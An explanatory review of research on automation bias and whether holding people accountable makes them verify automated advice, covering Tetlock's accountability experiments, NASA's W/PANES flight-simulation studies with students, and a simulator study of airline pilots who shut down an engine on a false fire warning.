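# Does Holding People Accountable for Performance Make Them Check Automated Advice More Often?

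## What are automation bias and accountability, and why might one reduce the other?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid in place of careful search and judgement. An automated aid is any system that monitors a situation, reports events or recommends what to do, such as a cockpit warning display, a navigation app or a program that flags suspicious spots on an X-ray. These aids are right most of the time, so relying on them is often sensible. The problem arises when the aid is wrong and the person could have noticed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots, traced the resulting errors to people using the aid's cues as a heuristic, or mental short cut, instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves. The problem has persisted since the 1990s and extends beyond aviation. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation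 bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of it and name healthcare, law and public administration as fields where people now take advice from AI.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to respond to an event because the automated aid did not report it. For example, someone who relies on a spell-checker might send a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the program didn't underline it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction or recommendation from the aid even though other available information contradicts it. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app into a one-way street despite a clearly visible no-entry sign.

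By definition, automation bias requires available information that contradicts the automated advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) explains that a pilot who follows a faulty instruction with no sign that anything is wrong has made an error but has not shown automation bias. The paper also describes an example from 1992 in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of these pilots, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

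Verification, or checking, means comparing a directive with independent information before acting on it, as when the driver looks at the road signs. Verification depth is how much of the necessary information a person looks at. Someone who reads only one of the three gauges needed to confirm a warning has checked, but shallowly.

In the mid-1990s researchers began to try accountability as a social remedy for automation bias. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, used it as a "debiasing" intervention with two groups of participants. The idea came from research on human judgement unrelated to machines.

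### What accountability is, and what it is not

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain or justify one's conduct to someone else. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, break it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Changing any of these changes the pressure on the person. For example, having to justify one's speed could easily push behaviour in the opposite direction from having to justify one's accuracy.

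Responsibility differs from accountability in that it doesn't depend on expecting to be questioned. A night nurse is responsible for a patient's dose even if no one will ever ask about it. The two do affect each other. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that decision aids can weaken the user's sense of responsibility and thereby erode accountability.

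Accountability differs from payment for results, because a bonus makes an answer more important without obliging anyone to defend it. *The social context of accountability*, an experiment on people who rate others' job performance, separated the two by having some raters expect feedback on their justifications and others expect a reward. The difference seems to matter in practice. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) cites earlier work in which making a judgement more important increased people's overconfidence, whereas accountability reduced it.

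Accountability also differs in what people answer for. Under outcome accountability, they answer for their results, with little regard to how they got them, as when a student must justify an accuracy score. Process accountability covers how they decided, with little regard to how things turned out. For example, a student might have to explain what they looked at before obeying a warning.

Laboratory studies mostly favour process over outcome accountability. In the studies reviewed in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), process accountability made people less inclined to keep putting money into failing projects, better at judging probabilities and more thorough in searching for information. One suggested reason is that demanding accuracy alone gives people no guidance on how to achieve it.

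Patil and colleagues have doubts about this record, however. Participants under process accountability usually did not know which procedures their evaluators would approve of, so they looked for the most defensible one. In a workplace with an official procedure, people might just follow it mechanically. Some of the outcome groups never faced an interviewer and instead earned a bonus for good results, which tests payment as much as accountability. Outcome accountability also sometimes worked better, for instance on tasks that called for holistic judgement. Still, the general pattern poses a slight problem for research on automation, because the best-known flight-simulation experiment, from 2000, asked students to justify results such as accuracy or tracking, not how they had used the aid.

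### When having to justify oneself improves thinking

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at Berkeley, ran experiments in the 1980s in which some participants expected to justify their views and others did not. The accountable participants were less likely to give too much weight to whatever they had learned first about a person. When they guessed an essay writer's real opinions, they made more allowance for the pressures on the writer. They were also less overconfident when predicting other people's behaviour.

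The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and his co-authors showed the limits of these benefits. They asked 325 participants about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. They told the unaccountable group that their answers were confidential and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions on tape to another participant. The experimenters described this person as liberal, described them as conservative, or gave no description. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others did so afterwards. Coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many sides of an issue a person recognised and how far they connected them.

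Among participants who wrote their thoughts first, those facing a listener of unknown views averaged 2.05 for complexity of thinking, against 1.56 in the unaccountable group. Tetlock and colleagues call this "preemptive self-criticism". People who can't guess what the listener wants to hear rehearse the objections in advance. When the listener's views were known, participants mostly conformed, moving left if they expected a liberal and right if they expected a conservative. Once people had committed to a position, accountability made their thinking simpler (1.39 with a listener of unknown views, 1.64 with no listener), because they put their effort into defending what they had already said.

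The gain was half a point near the bottom of a seven-point scale, and it was in how people wrote about politics. Participants did not have to look anything up, and there were no right or wrong answers.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider literature on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes matters worse. Tetlock later said in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. In his view, most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Some do harm. Tetlock and Mellers mention stronger attachment to losing investments and more distraction by details that carry little information, and Hall (2015)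 adds increased age stereotyping.

A flight simulation can meet Tetlock's conditions fairly easily. Before participants make any decisions, the experimenter can tell them that they will be held accountable, and participants who know only that the experimenter wants good flying have no opinion to copy. Accountability under these conditions makes people question their own reasoning, but it may not also make them check a gauge.

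### Why accountability might work on automation too

Linda Skitka, a co-author of the 1989 experiment on accountability, later studied automation bias with Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center. Researchers have offered three main explanations of the bias, and accountability bears on each differently.

Skitka and Mosier favoured the explanation that automation bias comes from saving effort. People tend to be "cognitive misers", who avoid mental work when they have an easier substitute, and reading an aid's message is much easier than reading a panel of instruments. Tetlock's theory starts from the same assumption, which helps explain why it seemed plausible that accountability would also reduce automation bias. If people think harder about the death penalty when they expect to be questioned on their views, they might also check the instruments when they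 expect to be questioned on their performance.

The main rival explanation is overtrust, in which people defer to the aid because they believe it is better than they are. Accountability should do less to reduce this kind of deference. Someone who sincerely believes the computer is better can follow it and feel well prepared for any interview, since "the computer recommended it" is an easy defence. The evidence on overtrust is mixed. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group at first found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted obedience to wrong recommendations when all the contrary data were easy to reach. In a later simulation, the group found the relationship relatively weak and argued that vigilance and effort matter far more when information is harder to get.

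Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of personal responsibility when several people share a task. People often work less hard in groups than alone, including when the task is watching a screen. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes in groups of three as they did alone. If an automated aid takes the place of a colleague, its user may leave the watching to it. Accountability should have its most direct effect here, because the demand for a justification falls on one person, who cannot share it with a machine.

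### The W/PANES flight simulation

Testing these ideas required a task in which an automated aid could fail while people could still see the correct information. NASA's Ames Research Center had a suitable program, the Workload/PerformANcE Simulation (W/PANES), which imitates an airline pilot's monitoring and steering work on a desktop computer. It divides the screen into four parts.

A target circle drifts around the top right of the screen, and the participant uses a joystick to keep it in line with a symbol of the aircraft. This tracking task never stops and requires the most constant attention. At the bottom right, a pink square travels across a map of waypoints, shown as red and blue triangles. Whenever the square reaches a triangle, the participant presses the button of the matching colour, as if radioing a position to a control tower. The bottom left has a set of gauges. If one enters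 its red zone, the participant presses that gauge's button. If three enter their red zones at once, the participant presses a reset button instead. A gauge that gets no response returns to normal after ten seconds.

The automated aid is in the top left of the screen, where it announces waypoint and gauge events and recommends the response. The map and gauges are on the same screen, so a participant can verify any directive by looking at them, but this means looking away from the tracking task.

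Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, used this set-up to compare people with and without the aid. Eighty students, half of them with the aid, each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes, containing 100 events in all. The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directives, and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no alert for six events and gave a directive that the instruments contradicted for six others. The averages below come from Skitka's report to NASA.

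| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | no directives given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid noticed 97% of the six unannounced events, while students with it noticed about 59%. If anything, these figures are too high, because any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. The aided students erred more often when the aid gave wrong directives. They followed about two thirds of them, and 23% of the group followed all six.

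Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. But the last two rows of the table show that the aided students did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it failed. As a rough calculation, if people had kept relying on the aid to the same degree, its overall benefit would have disappeared once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important, which they are not in a real cockpit, but it suggests why people get into the habit of following an aid, and why a useful remedy would have to make them check it without losing those 11 correct responses.

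The experiment recorded button presses but not where people looked. A student who followed a wrong directive may not have looked at the gauge, or may have seen it and believed the aid anyway.

A questionnaire after the flights gave some support to the idea that responsibility had shifted to the machine. The aided students rated how far the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and for the waypoints. Among 39 students, agreement correlated with omission errors at 0.44 and with commission errors at 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These sizeable correlations are roughly what one would expect if people were treating the aid as a colleague on watch, but they do not establish the cause. A student who had followed the aid all session might describe that afterwards as off-loading, whatever the reason for it. The belief that the aid made one's responses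 more accurate correlated with errors almost as strongly (0.44 and 0.59), so lost responsibility is hard to separate from trust.

Simple overtrust does not explain well why the students deferred to the aid either. It announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated about 81% on average.

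## What happened when students were held accountable for different parts of a simulated flight?

The students who followed two thirds of the wrong directives in the 1999 experiment knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges could not, but they did not expect to explain themselves to anyone. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told a new set of students to expect an interview and varied which part of the flight they would have to justify. Some of these students checked the aid more often than students who expected no interview, and others checked it less often.

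### Earlier experiments with students

The research team had been studying automation and accountability together since at least 1994, when Heers, Marchioro and colleagues published a one-page conference paper, *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*. A low-fidelity task, such as the W/PANES simulation, reproduces the kinds of work that pilots do without looking or feeling much like a cockpit. People who have never flown can learn W/PANES from a demonstration and a few minutes of practice, so researchers can test large numbers of students instead of a few airline pilots.

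Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) described parallel experiments on students and airline pilots in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Participants who saw themselves as accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors*, another of the team's conference papers from that year, reports the same result in students and pilots who felt accountable for their strategies in dealing with the automation. Burdick and colleagues found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

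These findings are hard to interpret because they are about how accountable people felt. A conscientious student might check the gauges often and also feel answerable for the flight, without either causing the other. Or checking might create the feeling, if students who had just spent the session comparing directives with gauges concluded that they must have felt accountable. The pilot study had a similar problem, because Mosier and colleagues found that the accountability instructions themselves made no significant difference. To find out whether accountability changes checking, the experimenters had to hold some people accountable and not others, and compare what they did.

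### Who had to justify what

The 2000 experiment had 181 participants, none of them pilots, who each flew five trials of W/PANES with an automated aid. There were five groups. The experimenters told the nonaccountable group that no one would record their performance and that they would not have to justify it. Students in the other four groups expected an interview in which they would have to justify one of the following:

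- their overall performance
- the accuracy of their responses
- the speed of their responses
- their tracking

The experimenters also needed a better record of what students looked at than the button presses of the 1999 experiment, so they added a second monitor to record students' checks of the aid. They could then compare the groups' checks as well as their errors.

Students who had to justify their overall performance or their accuracy checked the automated advice more often and made fewer errors than students who were not held accountable. Those who had to justify their speed or their tracking checked it less often than the students who were not held accountable.

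The second of these results is hard to reconcile with how the researchers defined accountability. In a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) quotes their definition of accountability as pressure "to attend to more information" and to combine it in more complicated ways. This definition includes the effect the experiment was supposed to look for. By that standard, the students who had to justify their speed or tracking were hardly accountable, since they sought less information about whether the aid was right. It seems clearer to say that all four groups were accountable, because they all expected to justify something, and that accountability increased checking in only two of them.

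### Why the demand matters

Checking helps a student meet some of these demands but makes others harder to meet. In the 1999 experiment, the aid issued 94 directives, of which 6 were wrong, so a student who checked every one would have caught an error about once in every 16 checks. Checking that much may be worth the effort for a student who has to defend an accuracy record.

Catching those six errors does not help a student who has to justify their tracking performance, and each of the 94 checks means looking away from a circle that never stops moving. Much the same is true of a student who has to justify their speed, because a check delays the button press. The proportion of wrong directives may have been different in the 2000 experiment, but the reasoning applies to any aid that is usually right.

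Events that the aid does not announce take even more effort to catch. With a wrong directive, the student at least knows when to look and which instrument to check. To notice an unannounced move into a gauge's red zone, the student has to keep scanning the gauges throughout the flight and will nearly always find nothing wrong. A student who cares mainly about tracking has little reason to do this.

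Other research also suggests that competing work encourages people to rely on automation. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) treat every additional task as something that makes people less willing to put effort into checking. They cite an experiment in which people relied too much on an automated monitoring system only if they also had two other tasks to do by hand. In the 2000 experiment, the tracking group had the same tasks as everyone else but a stronger reason to put one of them first.

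This would explain why these students checked even less than the nonaccountable students, who could divide their attention as they liked and evidently used some of it to check the aid. Students who had to justify their tracking or response times had a reason to focus on those instead. If this also happens at work, holding people accountable for the wrong thing could be worse than not holding them accountable at all. For example, a pharmacist whose manager asks only about waiting times has a reason to accept the computer's suggested dose without looking it up.

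The overall-performance group is harder to explain this way. Tracking and speed are both part of overall performance, so these students had reasons both for and against checking. They may have expected slightly unsteady tracking to be easier to defend than obeying a directive that a gauge plainly contradicted. Tetlock's idea of preemptive self-criticism suggests another explanation. A student who has to justify "overall performance" doesn't know which part of it the interviewer will pick on, so neglecting any part is risky. Both explanations are speculative, but if the second is right, this group came closest in the experiment to the conditions under which accountability improved people's thinking about politics.

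### Did the goal matter more than the interview?

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of research on overreliance, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) doubt that the experiment tested accountability. Telling students that they will have to justify their accuracy also tells them that accuracy is the goal. People often work harder when they have a specific goal, even if no one will question them about it. On this view, the experimenters could have found the same improvement without the interviews by asking one group to concentrate on accuracy.

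This objection fits most of the results well. It predicts that students with an accuracy goal would check more and students with a speed or tracking goal would check less, which is what happened. It arguably predicts the speed and tracking results better than Tetlock's theory does. If expecting to justify themselves made people more self-critical in general, we might expect all four accountable groups to have become at least somewhat more careful about the aid.

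The goal-setting explanation fits the overall-performance group less well. "Do well overall" is a very unspecific goal, and it doesn't make the gauges a higher priority than the tracking task. These students still checked more than the nonaccountable group. However, some of them may have taken overall performance to mean mainly getting the responses right, in which case they had an accuracy goal too.

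Skitka's report to NASA describes another W/PANES experiment that offers some indirect evidence. In it, 144 students flew four trials, half of the crews having one person and half having two. The experimenters did not make anyone accountable, but they varied the training. They told one group of crews that they *could* verify the aid's directives, which was the team's usual instruction, and a second group that they *must* verify all of them. A third group also had to verify every directive, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The aid gave six wrong directives.

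| Training | Wrong directives followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, plus training about the errors | 2.59 |

The difference in errors between crews told they "could" check and crews told they "must" was not statistically significant. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, and this made no significant difference either. Direct instructions to check therefore did not reliably reduce errors when no one had to justify anything. This is some evidence against the idea that the students in the 2000 experiment only needed to be told what to do.

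The result for crews told they "must" verify is only weak evidence against this idea, though. The experiment had about 32 crews for each kind of training, too few to measure the effect of "must" precisely. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the true effect could be anywhere from a slight increase in errors to a reduction of about one and a half errors out of six. "You must verify" also sets a procedure rather than a goal for results, so a student can satisfy it with a quick glance. An accuracy goal gives the student a reason to care whether the check finds anything.

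The experimenters had stressed to all of these students that their job was to perform correctly and accurately, but the students still followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Mentioning accuracy in general instructions is therefore not enough to make people check reliably. Parasuraman and Manzey could reply that a goal is hardly specific when everyone hears it alongside instructions for several other tasks. The students who expected to justify their accuracy knew it was the only thing they would have to justify.

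The experimental evidence therefore supports the idea that people focus their checking on whatever they expect to matter, but it gives weaker support to the idea that an interview is what makes it matter. Interviewing staff about their decisions takes time, and employers would have no reason to do it if stating a clear goal produced the same amount of checking.

### Was it the presence of another person?

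An interview also brings in another person, often one with some authority. Wilkins points out that researchers in earlier accountability experiments posed as authority figures and were present during the session. Students might check the gauges because someone important is nearby rather than because they are preparing to justify anything.

Psychologists have long known that the presence of other people can change how hard someone works. Skitka mentions a 1920 study in which 93% of participants came up with more word associations in company than alone. According to an influential theory from the 1960s, the presence of others strengthens whatever response is already dominant, which improves performance on familiar tasks and worsens it on unfamiliar ones. People can also put in less effort when they are together because they leave the work to each other.

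The crew experiment is a partial test. In the two-person crews, one student did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the display and worked through multiplication problems. Both were responsible for monitoring. The crews made about as many omission and commission errors as students working alone.

The result suggests that having another person present is not enough, although a fellow student with arithmetic to do is a poor substitute for an interviewer. The second student had no power to question the first and was equally responsible for anything they both missed. The procedure in the 1999 W/PANES experiment also makes it less likely that students were reacting to an authority figure nearby. Each student worked in a cubicle, and the experimenter moved to a separate station after giving the instructions. If the 2000 experiment used the same arrangement, the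 pressure on the accountable students came mostly from what they expected to happen afterwards.

### Was the nonaccountable group a fair comparison?

Unlike the other students, the nonaccountable students had no interview and believed that no one was recording their performance. Some of them may have concluded that the session didn't matter and tried less hard than participants normally would. That alone could explain why the overall-performance and accuracy groups looked careful by comparison.

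Research on group work makes this plausible. Dzindolet and colleagues use a theory in which people's effort depends on whether they believe that their contribution is needed, that success will lead to something, and that the result is worth the effort. People tend to work less when no one can identify or evaluate their contribution, or when success is unlikely to bring them anything. In one experiment, some participants had a 7 in 10 chance of a reward if their group produced enough ideas, while others had only about a 1 in 200 chance. Those with the lower chance did worse, even though they overestimated it.

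Dzindolet and colleagues did not think lack of evaluation would usually matter when a person works with a computer, because what the person did is normally clear and evaluated by someone. The instructions to the nonaccountable group removed this condition, since a student who believes the computer is saving nothing has no reason to try to improve a score or impress anyone.

Wilkins used a similar comparison and found no sign of reduced effort. Forty students played a 16-minute game in which they ran a hospital with a computer partner. Half expected an expert to interview them about their strategies. The experimenter told the other half that a hard-drive fault was preventing data collection, and left an unplugged drive next to the computer to make the story convincing. Afterwards, the students who believed no data was being collected rated their effort at 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared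 with 3.1 among those who expected an interview. The difference was not significant, and one would expect the first group's rating to be lower, not higher, if they had been slacking.

Their scores also suggest that they had not stopped trying. They treated an average of 82.6 patients in their own hospital, compared with 79.6 for the students who expected an interview. This was partly because the accountable students gave more of their staff to the computer partner, but a group that had stopped trying would probably not have treated more patients.

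This is only moderately reassuring about the 2000 experiment. Wilkins's players could see their scores during the game, which may have motivated them whether or not anyone was keeping the data. W/PANES is a duller monitoring task. Self-rated effort is also a poor guide to how closely people watch a display. In the 1999 experiment, students with and without the aid reported equal effort, even though those with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events. People can feel they are working hard while rarely looking at the gauges, especially if they are busy with a joystick.

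The speed and tracking groups provide better evidence. These students expected to justify their performance, so they had no reason to think the session didn't count. If low effort in the nonaccountable group were the whole explanation, all four accountable groups should have checked more than it did, but the speed and tracking groups checked less. The nonaccountable students must therefore have been doing some checking.

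Low effort among the nonaccountable students could still be part of the explanation. If they checked less than they would have under ordinary instructions, the experiment would exaggerate how much accountability for overall performance or accuracy helps. It would also understate the harm from accountability for speed or tracking, because those groups checked even less than the nonaccountable students.

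### Which comparisons would settle it?

The accuracy group and the nonaccountable group differ in whether students believe that someone is recording their performance, whether they have a specific goal, and whether they expect an interview. Adding three groups would separate the effects of these differences. The table shows the two existing groups and the three new ones.

| Group | Performance recorded | Specific goal | Interview expected |
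|---|---|---|---|
| Nonaccountable, as in 2000 | No | None | No |
| New: ordinary participants | Yes | None | No |
| New: accuracy goal only | Yes | Accuracy | No |
| Accountable for accuracy, as in 2000 | Yes | Accuracy | Yes |
| New: interview on an undisclosed topic | Yes | None | Yes |

If the nonaccountable students were slacking, ordinary participants should check more than those students did. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, students with only an accuracy goal should check about as much as those who also expect an interview. And if expecting to justify oneself matters in itself, students who don't know what the interview will be about should check more than ordinary participants. The students who don't know the topic would also help explain the overall-performance result, because they would show what happens when people have to prepare for questions about anything.

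The same approach would work for speed and tracking, with students given one of those goals but no interview. If their checking fell as far as it did in the accountable groups, the interview would have contributed little to the decline.

Ordinary participants, who were students given the team's usual instructions, followed 3.92 of six wrong directives in the 1999 experiment and 3.84 in the crew experiment. These figures are close enough to serve as a rough benchmark, even though the experiments used different students and different numbers of trials. If a nonaccountable group followed many more wrong directives on the same task, it would probably be making less effort than usual. Including ordinary participants in the same experiment would still be better, since small changes to the display or the training could shift the numbers.

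Separating the explanations would take many more participants than the original experiment had. If its five groups were about equal in size, each had around 36 students. An experiment with groups of that size has about a four in five chance of detecting a difference of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. Based on the variation in the crew experiment, that would be about 1.2 wrong directives out of six. Recording, goals and interviews might each account for only part of such a difference, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people, or nearly 150 per group.

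A process-accountability group, which has to justify how it used the aid, would also be worth adding because all four accountable groups in the 2000 experiment answered only for results. *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* had already linked more checking to feeling accountable for one's strategies with the automation. People who expect to be asked what they looked at before pressing a button have a fairly direct reason to check first.

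## Did accountability make airline pilots check more?

Airline pilots learn to confirm a warning before acting on it, and they answer for their flying throughout their careers. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick examined whether accountability would make them check automation more often. Holding pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. However, the pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Only the first result comes from an experimental comparison, so the second doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the extra checking.

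### The simulated flights

The experiment tested about 25 pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. According to Aviation Today, the simulated flights went from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters made some pilots more accountable for their performance than others.

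During the flights, the automation loaded clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control to change altitude, heading or radio frequency. Sometimes it loaded a clearance incorrectly and gave no warning. Pilots could catch the mistake by comparing the clearance with the cockpit displays. If they didn't notice the mistake, they made an omission error.

Overlooking a wrong setting can be fatal in a real aircraft. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes an Airbus A320 that crashed into mountains near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the mode they were using, their entry set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The two settings looked very similar in the cockpit.

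In the simulator, pilots missed up to 55% of the misloaded clearances. They noticed a wrong altitude or heading more often than a wrong radio frequency. These priorities are sensible, since flying at the wrong altitude can bring an aircraft close to another one, while a pilot on the wrong frequency will probably find out when nobody answers. The pilots seem to have focused their limited attention on the more important errors rather than ignoring the displays. Because detection varied with the type of error, the 55% figure depends heavily on which events the experimenters chose and is not a general rate at which pilots miss automation failures.

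Experienced pilots in the study were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. They cite this as a counterexample to a 2023 study of mammogram readings, which suggested that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation. However, the pilot study was so small that a handful of people could have produced the difference.

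### The false engine-fire warning

The experimenters also programmed the engine indication and crew alerting system, the display that warns pilots about engine problems, to give a false fire warning. During preparation, they had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that could confirm a fire, but none of these indicators supported the warning.

Every pilot shut down the engine, though Aviation Today reported that "virtually all" did. Yet on a questionnaire after the flight, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

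These answers rule out the simplest excuses for the error, since the pilots knew what they should check and did not regard shutting down the engine as the cautious choice when in doubt. They may have been quicker to believe there was a fire because pilots practise emergencies in simulators and expect things to go wrong there. But a pilot who expects a fire still has reason to check whether there is one.

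If every pilot shut down the engine in response to the false alarm, that includes the pilots in the accountable group and those who later reported feeling accountable. The better record of those who felt accountable must therefore come from the misloaded clearances. They may have noticed more of the automation's silent failures, but they were no more likely than the other pilots to resist the false alarm.

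This result comes from too few pilots to prove that accountability never helps with false alarms. If the accountable group had about a dozen members, the result is compatible with roughly one in five accountable pilots resisting such a warning, though most would still shut down a healthy engine.

### Remembering signs that were not there

When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, 67% remembered at least one supporting sign of fire that had not been present. Mosier and her co-authors called this "phantom memory". The pilots used these memories to justify shutting down the engine.

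Mosier later explained the effect as "false coherence", meaning that people see what they expect to see instead of what is there. Modern cockpit instruments are so reliable that they nearly always agree, and a real fire would normally produce several signs at once. An experienced pilot who sees one of these signs may think they see the others too. On this view, experience can make the problem worse, because it gives pilots a clearer idea of what the display should show.

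It is unclear when the pilots filled in the other signs. They may have believed during the flight that they had seen them, and so would have felt no need to check. Or they may have reconstructed the scene afterwards, when they had to make sense of what they had done. The second possibility resembles the 1989 experiment by Tetlock and his co-authors, in which people who had already committed to a position put their effort into defending it. The reminder about the five indicators might also have contributed, since it gave the pilots a recent list of signs they could misremember seeing.

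False memories are a problem for accountability as a remedy. An interview after the event is supposed to expose people who did not check, but a pilot who sincerely remembers three signs of fire can convincingly justify shutting down the engine. An employer who relied on such interviews would need a recording of the displays to compare with the pilot's account.

### What can the pilots' feelings of accountability show?

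The pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it. This was a post hoc analysis, so the researchers grouped the pilots by their answers afterwards instead of assigning them to groups at random. As with the earlier student results, careful people may both check more and feel more accountable. Random assignment avoids this problem by spreading careful people across the groups by chance.

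The feeling may also result from the checking, since a pilot who has just caught a misloaded altitude has good reason to feel answerable for supervising the automation. The 1999 W/PANES experiment illustrates how this can happen. In Skitka's report to NASA, students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid issued wrong directives followed fewer of those directives, with a correlation of −0.44. One might conclude that suspicion of the aid made them check. But students who compared directives with the gauges would also have discovered more wrong ones, so their suspicion could equally be a result of checking. (The report's text describes the pattern the other way round, with the students who thought the aid most reliable making the fewest errors. This seems to be a misreading, since a higher estimate of wrong directives means less perceived reliability.)

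Another reason for caution is that the pilots may not have reported accurately how accountable they felt. Two thirds of them misremembered what had been on the screen during the engine fire, and nearly all had acted against the rule they endorsed on the questionnaire. The pilots' errors in the simulator are firmer evidence because they were things the pilots did or failed to do.

Wilkins found no standard measure of felt accountability, so the thesis used a single new question about how prepared players felt to justify their decisions to an interviewer. In the hospital game, students who expected an interview shared significantly more resources with their computer partner, but they did not rate themselves as significantly more prepared. The pilot study found almost the reverse, since the instructions did not change behaviour but people's reported feelings correlated with it. Wilkins's question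 may have measured confidence more than accountability, because someone can feel very accountable and badly prepared. Still, the two studies suggest that a person's rating does not reliably show what the experimenter told them.

The study of pilots was also small. In a small group, only a large difference can be statistically significant, so the differences that reach significance tend to be overestimates. Searching for other patterns after the main comparison failed to show a difference makes this problem worse, because it gives researchers more chances to find a significant result.

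Feeling accountable might still make people check, and we would expect this correlation if it did. A better test would ask pilots before the flight how accountable they feel, so that their performance could not influence their answers. Even then, a correlation could arise because careful people feel more accountable to begin with.

### Why did the instructions make no difference?

The study may have been too small to detect a difference. If the pilots were split evenly, each group had about a dozen people. With groups that size, an effect would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is very large for a few sentences of instruction. The study would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of two thirds of a standard deviation, the size that the 2000 experiment with students could detect fairly reliably. Accountability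 may therefore have helped the pilots as much as it helped some of the students, even though the difference among pilots wasn't significant.

Another explanation is that the pilots already felt accountable. Airlines test their pilots regularly, and investigators examine their decisions after an accident. Pilots used to this scrutiny might treat a NASA simulation as another test, whatever the experimenter told them. The instructions would then have added little to the accountable group's motivation, and the comparison group would have felt accountable too. Students have no professional reputation to protect in a simulated cockpit, so the instructions could affect them more.

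This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit easily with the study's other findings. If all the pilots had felt highly accountable, the researchers would have had little variation to relate to checking, yet they found enough to divide the pilots into groups that behaved differently. And if the pilots already felt professionally accountable in the simulator, that was not enough to stop pilots from missing up to 55% of the misloaded clearances or from shutting down a healthy engine. The more experienced pilots, who had been professionally accountable for longer, missed more.

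Another possibility is that the instructions made pilots feel more accountable, but that feeling did not lead them to check. A pilot can respond to scrutiny by flying more smoothly, following procedures more closely or reacting faster to warnings. Reacting faster could make a false engine-fire warning more dangerous. To distinguish this explanation from the others, researchers would need to know whether the instructions changed how accountable the pilots felt, and then follow a larger group to see whether their checking changed too.

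### How the result became more favourable

The two conference abstracts from 1996 are more encouraging than the 1998 paper, but their results concern people who perceived themselves as accountable, and neither gives the result of the intervention itself. Mosier and colleagues presented their experiments as tests of "accountability pressures", and Burdick and colleagues went further by putting "the ameliorating effects of accountability" in their title.

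Mosier's 2009 article also describes the pilots who felt more accountable but leaves out the finding that the experimenters' demands had no significant effect. It suggests that accountability encourages the step-by-step analysis that electronic cockpits require.

| Publication | What people felt accountable for | Reports that the accountability demands had no significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, 1996 abstract | Their strategies for using the automation | No |
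| Burdick and colleagues, 1996 abstract | Their accuracy or performance | No |
| The 1998 pilot paper | Their performance and their strategies for using the automation | Yes |
| Mosier, 2009 | Their interactions with the automation | No |

The descriptions of what people felt accountable for also vary. Loose wording may explain some of the variation, and the 1996 abstracts cover students as well as pilots. But if the questionnaire allowed several definitions of feeling accountable, the researchers could have tried more than one before finding a group that checked more. It would help to know how many definitions they tried and whether people who felt accountable checked more under all of them.

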